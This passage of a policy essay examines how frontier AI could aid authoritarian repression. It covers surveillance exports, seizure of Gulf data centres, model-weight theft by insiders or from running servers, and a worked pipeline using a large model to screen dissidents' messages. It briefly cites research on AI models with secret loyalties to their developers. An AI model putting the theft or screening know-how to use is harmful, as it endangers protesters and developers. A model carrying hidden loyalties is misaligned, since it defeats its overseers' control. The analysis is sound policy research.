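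A Chinese model would also come with Beijing's censorship, which may differ from the censorship the buyer wants. In a November 2025 experiment that Just Security describes, DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about Chinese labour organising than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but suppressed more of it. A foreign ruler would have to retrain the model to protect his own reputation.

### Do exporters create repression or serve it?

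One view is that exporters spread repression to places that would otherwise have less of it. An article in Just Security calls China a "pivotal enabler" of authoritarian regimes, and Anthropic says that Chinese exports have helped autocrats abroad stifle dissent. Recorded Future (2025) reports that Russian interception companies promote their products at trade shows in several regions, and that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Cuba and Nicaragua have bought from them.

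The opposing view is that governments decide to repress and then buy the tools to do it. EFF's *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026) describes how Arab governments spent heavily on internet monitoring after the 2011 uprisings, with foreign vendors setting up the systems. Beraja and colleagues found a link between unrest and purchases that fits this account, because the purchases do not precede the unrest.

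Buyers can also find sellers in democracies, as we would expect if demand drives the trade. Germany had 124 deals for "smart city" surveillance, second to China's 158. An Israeli company supplied Brazil's federal police. The Atlantic Council's *Surveillance Technology at the Fair* (2021) found private firms selling interception and intrusion tools to both NATO's allies and its adversaries. Only 3 of the 23 American companies in the Beraja database had a policy restricting such sales.

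Companies in democracies have supplied even China. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found Nvidia and Intel had sold chips to Sugon, a Chinese company whose marketing openly mentioned surveillance. Both suppliers had promoted Sugon as a success story, and later said they had not known the technology might be used to violate the rights of Uighurs.

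Demand therefore explains most of the trade, but supply matters for governments that other sellers refuse. PortaOne says it cancelled its contract when it discovered the Iranian customer, while Protei was still discussing a training visit in 2021. A government under heavy sanctions may be unable to get a system unless a supplier like Protei is willing to sell to it, whereas Thailand or Brazil could more easily buy elsewhere.

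### Whose risk is it?

An access state's misuse should count as risk from the developer state only to the extent that it would not have happened without the developer state's support. If a government buys Chinese cameras when it could have bought German ones, China has added little to the harm. China adds much more if it gives a security service technology that nobody else would sell, or if it runs the technology itself and could shut it off.

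By this standard, Russia is largely responsible for the Iranian cases even though it has no frontier laboratory, because a state can help another repress its people without developing frontier AI. If a Chinese company hosted a frontier model for a foreign secret police, China would be responsible for much of the resulting harm, because Beijing could order the company to stop. An open-weight release would add less harm, since other developers publish models that are only somewhat worse. The same standard applies to the United States when a government uses Claude to build a surveillance system.

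Amodei already attributes some of this harm to China, because his entry on the CCP includes the autocracies that import Chinese surveillance technology. This makes China look more dangerous and the states that only have access to frontier models look less so. It changes which government gets the blame, but not the danger to a protester whom FindFace identifies in the Tehran metro.

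## What would a government gain by seizing a data centre on its soil?

A government that seized a large AI data centre would gain enough chips to run millions of AI agents at once. It probably would not get the closed model running on them, because the operating company could lock or erase the model from abroad. The government would also struggle to replace the chips as they wore out. Amodei sees seizure as the danger of large data centres in undemocratic states. The Gulf is the best test of his view, because American companies are helping two monarchies there, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, build some of the largest AI sites outside the United States.

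Neither government would need to seize a data centre to spy on its own people. Since July 2026 the Emirati government, including its armed forces, has been able to buy advanced American chips without a licence, and a few hundred chips can screen the messages of 10 million people. Seizing a huge site would matter more to other countries, for instance if the government used it to attack thousands of foreign networks at once.

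### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Developers measure a data centre by the power it can draw, because power limits how many chips it can run. Plans for the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi call for 5 gigawatts (GW). At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the ruling family is already involved in the project. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the data centre, so they will control what runs in it.

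Most of the campus has not been built yet. In December 2026 Khazna, a subsidiary of G42, finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (MW), 4% of the planned capacity, and started commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a separate 100 MW data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

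War has changed the plans for the later phases. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. In September Reuters' sources said officials would probably spread the later phases across the country and were considering interceptors against drones and missiles, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was going as planned. If these defences go ahead, Emirati soldiers will probably be stationed at some of the sites from the start.

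### Saudi Arabia's smaller start

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, and the state oil company, Aramco, has a 49% stake. Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), but it has started building much less. In September 2026 Humain and another Saudi company, DataVolt, began work on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

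In October Humain announced up to 84 MW of additional capacity with Nvidia, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Two state loans followed in November. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that one pays for chips that will use about 25 MW, and the other for substations and power lines that could supply 1 GW. Saudi Arabia is preparing its electricity supply long before it has the chips, and Hancock (2026) warns in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain may struggle to secure customers.

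A Saudi seizure would differ from an Emirati one. Humain, which the Saudi government owns, is borrowing from the state to buy its own chips, so the government already controls them. It would only have to break Humain's contracts with the foreign customers that rent them.

### Who may buy American chips?

US policy treats the two countries differently. On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that moved the Emirates into a group of favoured countries made up mostly of NATO members and other close allies. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), still requires licences for advanced AI chips but exempts a list of buyers. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names the companies:

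| Buyer in the Emirates | Does it need a licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, but they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes, but the bureau intends to review applications favourably |
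| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define "become" a US company. If G42 only had to move its headquarters on paper, the condition would do little to loosen Sheikh Tahnoun's control. The exemptions do not override the rules against particular uses and users, and the bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE to watch for diversion.

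Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group, so exporters still need licences to send advanced chips to Humain. The US government can therefore block individual shipments to the kingdom, but it would have to change the rule to block shipments to the Emirati government.

### Is either country a developer state?

The Emirates have trained their own language models for several years. The best known are the Falcon models from the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) reports that the Falcon models were trained from scratch, the latest on about 256 Nvidia H100 chips. Abu Dhabi releases the models openly and set up a $300 million foundation to promote them abroad. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, a model built mainly for Arabic.

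A country is a developer state only if it trains models close to the frontier. The recent Chinese models that Will DePue examined needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, each more than twice as powerful as an H100. Falcon was a much smaller effort by that measure, and in late 2026 neither Gulf country had a model that competed with the best Chinese or American ones. Both are still access states, though the Emirates have more experience of building models than most access states.

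The United Arab Emirates could start developing frontier models without seizing a data centre. Its government can import chips freely, G42 can too until at least April 2027, and money is not a problem. Its main shortage is of engineers who know how to train a frontier model, and it could try to hire more.

### Half of the government on AI agents

According to Gunitsky, the Emirates also plan to have AI agents run half of the federal government's operations within two years. Such an agent might process a visa application or check a company's tax return, passing only difficult cases to an official. The plan makes the country one of the world's most ambitious users of AI, but does not bring it closer to building frontier models.

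Stargate UAE could supply the computing power. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the completed cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models.

If the agents run on OpenAI's models, a seizure would disrupt the government that carried it out, because OpenAI could withdraw the models the same day. The government could reduce this risk by using open-weight models for routine work, which is most of what a federal office does.

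### What happens after soldiers enter the building

If the Emirates fell out with the United States after Stargate UAE was finished, they could send soldiers to seize the data centre. Taking the buildings would be easy, since G42's staff could let the soldiers in.

The government would then have to keep the power and cooling on. Local engineers could probably manage this, because the government controls the grid and a G42 subsidiary constructed the buildings. They would have to keep any interruption short, because densely packed AI chips overheat within minutes if the cooling stops.

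The software would be a bigger problem. The operators could cancel every local administrator's account and erase the servers remotely as soon as they heard of the raid. The government could prevent this by cutting the cables to the outside world first, but the operators might have programmed the servers to lock if they lost contact with headquarters. Without working accounts, the government's engineers would have to wipe the servers and install their own software. Some servers only start software that carries an approved digital signature, so the engineers might not get all of them working.

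The government would also need specialists in networks and in running large models to make the chips work together. Foreign staff would leave if they could. G42 has people with some of these skills, but a poorer host country might have almost none. No government is publicly known to have seized an AI data centre, so any estimate of how long this would take is a guess, but weeks or months seems more likely than days.

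Once the site was running, it would slowly decline. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the government could not replace them, it would still have more than three-quarters of them after five years. It could keep some servers going with parts from others. Outdated chips would be a bigger problem than breakdowns. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), Humain's order moves from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in late 2026 to the newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. A government under American sanctions would be stuck with the older chips while its rivals bought the newer systems.

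The Emirates would have lost more than they gained by seizing the campus in December 2026. They would have gained two buildings that were still being tested and given up the other 96% of the project, along with future American chips and models. They would also have antagonised the United States, which has troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, near the site, and whose help they need against Iran.

The incentive to seize a data centre grows as the campus nears completion, because there is more to take and less still to be delivered. It would grow faster if Washington first cut off the country's access to chips and models, since the government would then have much less reason to leave the site alone. The American threat of a cut-off therefore deters seizure only until Washington carries it out.

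### Chips are easier to take than the model

A government that only wants the chips doesn't need the operator's model. It can download an open-weight model and run it on the wiped servers.

The closed model would be much harder to capture. A careful operator encrypts the stored weights and keeps the key elsewhere, possibly in another country. But the chips need decrypted weights to answer requests, so a running server holds a usable copy in its memory. Switching the server off would erase that copy. Engineers who reached the server while it was running might be able to extract the weights, although recent Nvidia chips can protect their memory even from someone with physical access.

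Open seizure is close to the worst way for a government to get the model itself. A spy inside the company would have a better chance than soldiers. If an employee quietly copied the weights, the operator would not know to erase anything, and the government would keep its contracts, its chips and its good relations with Washington. The host government has some advantages in arranging this, since it knows who works at the site and can watch, bribe or threaten them.

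The stolen model would also lose its value quickly. If open-weight models stay about three months behind, a model stolen on its release day would give the government about three months' advantage over anything it could download. In cybersecurity the advantage would last six or seven months. These periods would be longer if companies stopped publishing their best models, or if the spy stole an unreleased one.

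### How much AI fits in a gigawatt?

Two recent projects show how many chips a gigawatt can power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and a little more than 200 MW, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. Humain's 84 MW will power about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. The estimates may differ because newer chips use more power, or because one estimate includes more of the cooling.

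The number of agents depends on the model. The weights of Amazon's Ergo take up 1.1 terabytes, and a server with eight Blackwell chips has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so it can hold a copy and still have room for the text the model is working on.

Each copy serves many agents at once. DeepSeek's published figures, adjusted for Ergo's larger size, imply that a server can write about 10,000 tokens a second. If each agent writes 20 tokens a second, which is several times faster than people speak, one server can support 500 of them. Agents also have to read, so suppose that half of the servers do nothing else:

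| | At 2 kilowatts per chip | At 3.1 kilowatts per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a 1 GW site | 500,000 | 320,000 |
| Copies of Ergo | 62,000 | 40,000 |
| Agents working at once | 15 million | 10 million |

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. DeepSeek measured its speeds on older chips, so a Blackwell server should run more agents, but agents that handle long documents would need more memory, so a server would run fewer of them. The estimate fits Amodei's expectation that the cluster used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027. The 200 MW that Khazna finished in December would support 2 or 3 million agents.

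Surveillance needs only a tiny part of a 1 GW site. About 240 chips, less than a thousandth of the site's total, could screen the messages of 10 million people, roughly the population of the Emirates. Even having a model reason at length about every message would take at most about 1.5% of the chips. A government would need the rest only for much larger projects, such as searching the software of every foreign power company for flaws.

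Ten million agents that are a few months behind can overwhelm countries with little AI of their own. But they would do worse against the United States, which has far more computing power and would be using better models.

### Could a seized site train a frontier model?

Amodei's premise is that a large data centre does not give a country "the ability to push the frontier". A lack of hardware would not be the reason, since a 1 GW site would have at least a hundred times as many chips as DePue's largest estimate for a Chinese training run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider 100 MW too small to train a frontier model today, but Khazna's first two buildings have twice that.

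Training also takes skilled people, who have to prepare trillions of words of data, spot problems in a run that lasts for months, and choose which of many methods to try. Much of this knowledge is unpublished. A government that had just seized a data centre would have trouble hiring experienced people, since most of them work for the American and Chinese companies it would be competing against. American companies would also try to stop it from training on their models' outputs, a shortcut that helped the Chinese laboratories.

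The government could still do some useful training. With a gigawatt of capacity, it could go well beyond the fine-tuning that most downloaders can manage. It might produce a good model a year or so behind the frontier, which would make it a weak developer state.

Amodei's own forecast, however, weakens his distinction between running AI and developing it. He thinks that AI may soon build the next generation of AI without human help. If he is right, a government that seized a data centre and stole a frontier model would have the chips, and a good enough model could do the work of the hundreds of rare engineers the government would otherwise need. It could then keep improving its models by itself, though it would probably still fall behind the leading companies, which would have more and newer chips.

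### Pressure without soldiers

A host government could get user data, and possibly access to the model, from a foreign operator without seizing the data centre. It could pass a law requiring the operator to store local users' requests in the country and hand them over on demand. This would expose a journalist who used the model to organise her notes, though it would not reveal the weights. The government could also detain an engineer until the company gave it a password. A company can protect the model by making sure that nobody in the country can unlock it alone, but the government could still detain the engineer.

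The Emirates can also use money as a gentler form of pressure than seizure. In return for American chips, they agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut their AI ties with China. OpenAI signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, state investment funds and energy companies in autumn 2026, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). At the same time, funds from the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion for the company. Nobody has shown that Abu Dhabi asked for anything improper in exchange. But if OpenAI's investigators found that an Emirati security agency was misusing its models, they would have to recommend banning a government that might be the company's landlord, customer and investor.

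This pressure works best if the host doesn't push too hard. The Stanford FSI memo warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then take their business elsewhere. An open threat to Stargate UAE would alarm other companies with servers in the Gulf. A government is therefore more likely to quietly ask a company to overlook one ministry's account than to seize a data centre, and outsiders would find the request harder to detect.

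### Should American companies build in the Gulf?

In a footnote, Amodei accepts that there are arguments for large data centres in countries with different forms of government, particularly if companies from democracies control them, because they could help democracies compete with China. He thinks these data centres pose little risk unless they are very large, but on balance he advises caution about putting very large ones in countries where the rule of law is weaker.

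The commercial argument for building data centres in the Gulf is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries, and the Emirates came first. Building there takes about 22 months, against 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, and each year of delay costs an American site about $550 million. That calculation did not include the war. If the war delayed construction by only six months, a data centre in the Emirates would be worth 1.7% less than one in the United States, and in a long war the Emirates would drop to sixth place. The war has therefore made it cheaper for companies to follow Amodei's advice.

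Supporters of the exports also argue that if the United States refuses to sell, Gulf governments will buy from Huawei, and Washington will lose both the business and any say in how those governments use the chips. The Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China is good evidence for this view, because the United States obtained it by offering chips and could not have done so by refusing to sell them. The warning about Huawei was less convincing in 2026, because Huawei could not make enough chips for its Chinese customers. A Gulf country that was refused American hardware would mostly have had to wait. The argument will get stronger if Huawei's output catches up with Chinese demand.

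US policy has moved towards the supporters. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It exempted close allies and capped how many chips most other countries, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could import. The cap would have put into law something like Amodei's caution about very large sites.

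The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there would be none, according to Morgan Lewis. The government has instead made separate rules for particular countries and customers. It enforces the licence requirement for some groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China, even if those companies take delivery in the Emirates, according to Mondaq. It also issued the July rule for the Emirates and the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf countries.

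The critics' main worry is China. US officials had argued among themselves over licences for G42, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule leaves no room for that debate. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company connected to President Trump. If such ties make Washington reluctant to punish the Emirates, they weaken the threat of a cut-off, the main deterrent to a seizure.

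Neither side has said much about the people who live in the Gulf. Amodei doesn't define "very large", but his concern about size makes sense only for dangers to other countries, because the 240 chips that could screen a small nation's messages would draw less than one megawatt. The Emirati government can buy that many chips without a licence.

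## Does more capable AI make repression more effective?

More capable AI probably does make repression more effective, but the best evidence concerns tools much cheaper than a frontier model. Between 2014 and 2020, face recognition seems to have reduced unrest in the parts of China where the police bought the most. Frontier models can also judge whether something a person has written should worry the police, although someone still has to make the arrest. An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier can do most of this reading too, so access states can also benefit.

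### Watching officials or replacing them

A ruler relies on people to watch the population, judge who is dangerous and use force, and any of them may fail him. An informer can protect a neighbour, and a soldier can refuse to fire. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) describes officials who leak, stall or refuse to cooperate as quiet guardians of democracy, and expects autocrats to use AI to root them out.

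Gunitsky and Schneier see two ways in which AI could free a ruler from unreliable subordinates. The first is to monitor them more closely. Software can detect changes in an official's spending, and it has no interests of its own, whereas a human informant might want the official's job. China tried this with an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

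Gunitsky suspects that Zero Trust worked too well. If so, a more capable model would have found more corruption and met more resistance. Even with AI, a ruler who wants to watch his officials needs other officials to hand over the data and act on the results.

The second way is to replace the subordinates with AI. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors don't exist, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't interrupt a live broadcast with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. This was an ambition, and AI that can read the news can't necessarily run a police force.

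Gunitsky and Schneier object that either method leaves the ruler vulnerable to digital praetorians, the engineers who run the system. Gunitsky adds that a government cannot know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep the whole profession content. A ruler might still accept this risk, since a few hundred engineers are easier to pay and watch than a hundred thousand police officers. The objection also depends on AI systems continuing to need engineers. Gunitsky thinks they will for the foreseeable future, but spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run themselves.

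### Face recognition and unrest in China

The most careful measurement is in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the economists who studied surveillance exports. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in the north-east ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

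Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol, so to this extent the software was already replacing people.

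It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy face recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. To get around this, the economists used local weather, which the police cannot control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. They used 18 weather measurements to predict how much unrest each prefecture should have had, then checked whether there was less where the police already owned more AI.

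A one-standard-deviation increase in face recognition AI reduced the effect of favorable weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and cameras reduced it by half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which counts against the explanation that the calmer places were simply richer or better run.

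In the paper's first calculation, the margin of error for the effect of face recognition runs from almost zero to about a half. The method also measures only protests that depend on the weather, and people who would protest in any weather may be harder to deter. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites China Dissent Monitor data showing that public dissent in China kept rising as digital surveillance expanded. Face recognition could still have reduced protests, because there might have been even more without it.

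The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Many of these were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which gave the police better tools. An access state that imports face recognition also gets the better tools, but its spending helps a foreign industry grow.

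### One real threat in 10,000 people

Face recognition mostly compares a face with faces already on file. Finding opponents whom nobody has yet identified is much harder, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that better AI will not solve the problem. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies action. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people and cause resentment, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. The paper calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

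Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat, and a government screens a city of a million people with a system that is 99% accurate for both threats and innocent people. The system catches 99 of the 100 real threats, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a hundred of the people flagged is a real threat. If checking each person takes a day, checking them all would take one officer about 40 years.

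Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". This is true only if the error rate stays the same. With a given model, a government can reduce false alarms only by missing more threats, but a better model can reduce both kinds of error. If the system still catches 99 of the 100 threats, the list changes like this:

| Innocent people flagged, as a rate | Innocent people flagged, out of a million | Share of the list who are real threats |
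|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

At a rate of 0.01%, half of the people on the list are real threats, and one officer could check all of them in less than a year.

A large language model could plausibly bring the government closer to that rate. A program that needs little computing power could do the first screening, and the large model could then read the last 1,000 messages of each of the 10,000 people flagged. That is about a billion tokens, which one server could process in roughly half a day at the speed estimated earlier for Amazon's Ergo. If the second reading were also 99% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first screening, it would leave about 100 innocent people on the list and wrongly clear only one real threat.

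The two programs' mistakes would overlap somewhat, though. Both might wrongly flag a novelist who writes thrillers about coups, for example. The improvement would therefore be smaller, but even a tenfold reduction in false alarms would save the police a lot of work. It would also ease a bottleneck that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, in which alerts pile up because humans have to verify them.

### What better models cannot fix

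The rarity of real threats causes a second problem that better models do not solve. The police can check a face match by asking for identity papers, but they can't check whether someone would have led a protest next year, especially after locking that person up. Without reliable answers, the government cannot tell whether its system wrongly flags 1% of innocent people or 0.01%. It also has few past cases to train a model on. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore have good reason to say that confirming a suspect's identity is a different kind of task from picking suspects out of millions.

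Errors also add up if the screening is continuous. A system with a false alarm rate of 0.01% per day would flag about 36,000 innocent people out of a million within a year if its mistakes fell on different people each time.

How much false alarms matter depends on the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that they cause a backlash, but people who are only put on a watch list may never find out. A government that persecutes an entire minority may not consider the arrest of innocent people an error. Carrozza and colleagues call Xinjiang the most notable case of digital control working as intended. The Chinese government combines phone tracking, biometric data and AI risk scores there to control the Uyghurs.

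People also adapt to surveillance. They invent slang, leave their phones at home and stop doing whatever they think will get them flagged, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate. Better language models can often work out a new pun from its context, while a keyword filter needs someone to add it to a list. No model can monitor a conversation held in person with no phones nearby, but organising by word of mouth is slow and reaches fewer people, so the government still gets part of what it wanted.

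The last problem is that officials falsify the data. They report less unrest when their superiors punish them for it, and may exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies selling surveillance systems also overstate how reliable their products are. A more capable model could catch some of these lies by comparing databases, as Zero Trust did, but the problem would largely remain because officials who expect to be caught have a strong incentive to get such a system shut down.

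### Repression spoils the censors' data

Repression can also make censorship software worse. The software learns from examples of what people write, but people in a repressive country avoid writing what they think, so its training data contains too little real dissent. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested the idea. Yang used a Chinese social media company's model to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. The more repression there was, the less accurate AI became at censorship. It was least accurate during political crises, when people say what they had previously kept to themselves and the government most needs censorship.

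Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese speakers made the software significantly more accurate. The improvement has limits because, as Farrell points out, people abroad talk about different things than people in China would if they were free to.

Frontier models should have less of this problem because their developers train them on text from all over the world, including the kind of uncensored discussion that helped in Yang's experiment. A model trained only on approved text would be at a disadvantage. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and freedom.

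A government that downloads a frontier model therefore benefits from uncensored text written in other countries. Yang (2023) argues in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that autocracies gain more than democracies from exchanging data, because they collect valuable data from democracies, while the data democracies receive is distorted by repression. This advantage is available both to China and to states that only have access to frontier models. It is probably smaller for a country whose language few people speak abroad, since models have less uncensored text in that language to learn from.

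Some evidence suggests that Chinese censors want to use large language models. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) describes a dataset, leaked in 2025, of 133,000 examples of content for a model to flag, on subjects such as corruption, political satire, labour disputes and Taiwan. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted in comments to TechCrunch that a model trained this way would be much more efficient and precise than keyword filters and manual review.

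### Red codes in Henan

China's pandemic health codes show how much control a government can get from simple software. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or even leaving home. Some people got red codes by mistake. According to a Chinese news report from March 2020, cited by Anastasopoulos and Lian, errors in mobile phone location data caused some wrongful quarantines.

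In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The officials already knew whom they wanted to stop, so they didn't need a model to predict who might protest. Better AI could have corrected the health code system's location errors, but it would have made no difference in Henan, where officials could already use the codes to block travel.

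Anastasopoulos and Lian see the health codes as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government keeps tightening its controls until it suddenly has to loosen them. In November 2022, protests against the lockdowns broke out in several cities, and on 7 December the government lifted many of the restrictions. The episode is weaker evidence about AI than they suggest, because people were angry about being locked in for long periods and would have been angry even if every code had been correct.

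Surveillance was more useful for punishing protesters afterwards than for stopping the protests. The protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to filter. A newer model might recognise a blank sheet as a protest sign, but by then the crowd would already be in the street. The authorities later detained some of the protesters.

### Who makes the arrests?

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing". A ruler can know who his opponents are and still depend on people who may refuse to act against them. Iran installed cameras to catch women without headscarves, but many women kept defying the rule, and in January 2026 the government needed live ammunition to put down mass protests.

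Lian's argument is strongest for protests on that scale, but surveillance can keep a protest from growing so large. According to the Human Rights Foundation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that police had used face recognition in the arrests of hundreds of people. At first the police used it to identify people who had been at demonstrations, but after the invasion of Ukraine they began using it to intercept people before they could protest.

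Two police officers told to stop one person at a metro station on the way to a demonstration are much less likely to refuse than soldiers ordered to fire into a crowd. AI that helps police make such stops can therefore reduce the loyalty a ruler needs, even if it replaces no officers.

China also has neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations that can act on what the software finds. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may make the most difference in countries that never built such a network, because they can now buy surveillance systems that took China decades to develop. They mention interest from Myanmar's military junta and from more democratic governments, including Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. But a government that buys these systems still needs people to act on what they find, so a new autocracy may get better at identifying opponents long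 before it can arrest more of them.

### What have frontier models added?

Face recognition has a measured effect on unrest, and court records document its use. Russian officials make larger claims for it. The Insider reports that in July 2026 the head of Russia's Investigative Committee said the committee's software could go through terabytes of video and identify hundreds of suspects. This was specialised biometric software rather than a frontier model.

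Surveillance software could save labour before today's models existed. CNAS (2020), an American think tank, pointed out that software could monitor people's text messages and movements without anyone being paid to do it. Those programs mostly searched and sorted. A frontier model can also assess a whole file and write the report, which used to require a trained analyst.

The clearest known example is the Chinese religious affairs office that replaced analysts with Claude, but we can't tell from the number of investigations it produced how many were accurate or what happened to the people in them. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, also describes Chinese authorities using large language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. There is an estimate of how much face recognition reduces protest, but no comparable one for language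 models.

Machines that replace police and soldiers, such as the drone swarms Amodei fears, are still a forecast. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader could have an AI workforce loyal to him alone. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, however, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even human-level AI gives no reason to expect a bureaucracy without people.

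If the sceptics are right, frontier AI will mainly let governments read more at lower cost, and developing their own models would add little to repression.

If AI does replace the engineers and soldiers, a ruler's survival will depend on whose orders the AI follows, and a government that controls the training can decide that. An access state would have to trust the developer, since Davidson and colleagues warn that a model could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A dictator who entrusted his army to a downloaded model could lose his life if its developer had given it such loyalties.

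## Are the most repressive states the ones with the least AI?

Most of the world's harshest governments have very little AI, but China and Saudi Arabia are exceptions. Thirteen countries score lower than China in the best-known index of political freedom, and none trains models near the frontier. Saudi Arabia has the same score as China and is starting to build very large data centres. Iran and North Korea repress their people brutally with hardly any AI of their own, so a country's lack of AI does little to protect its people.

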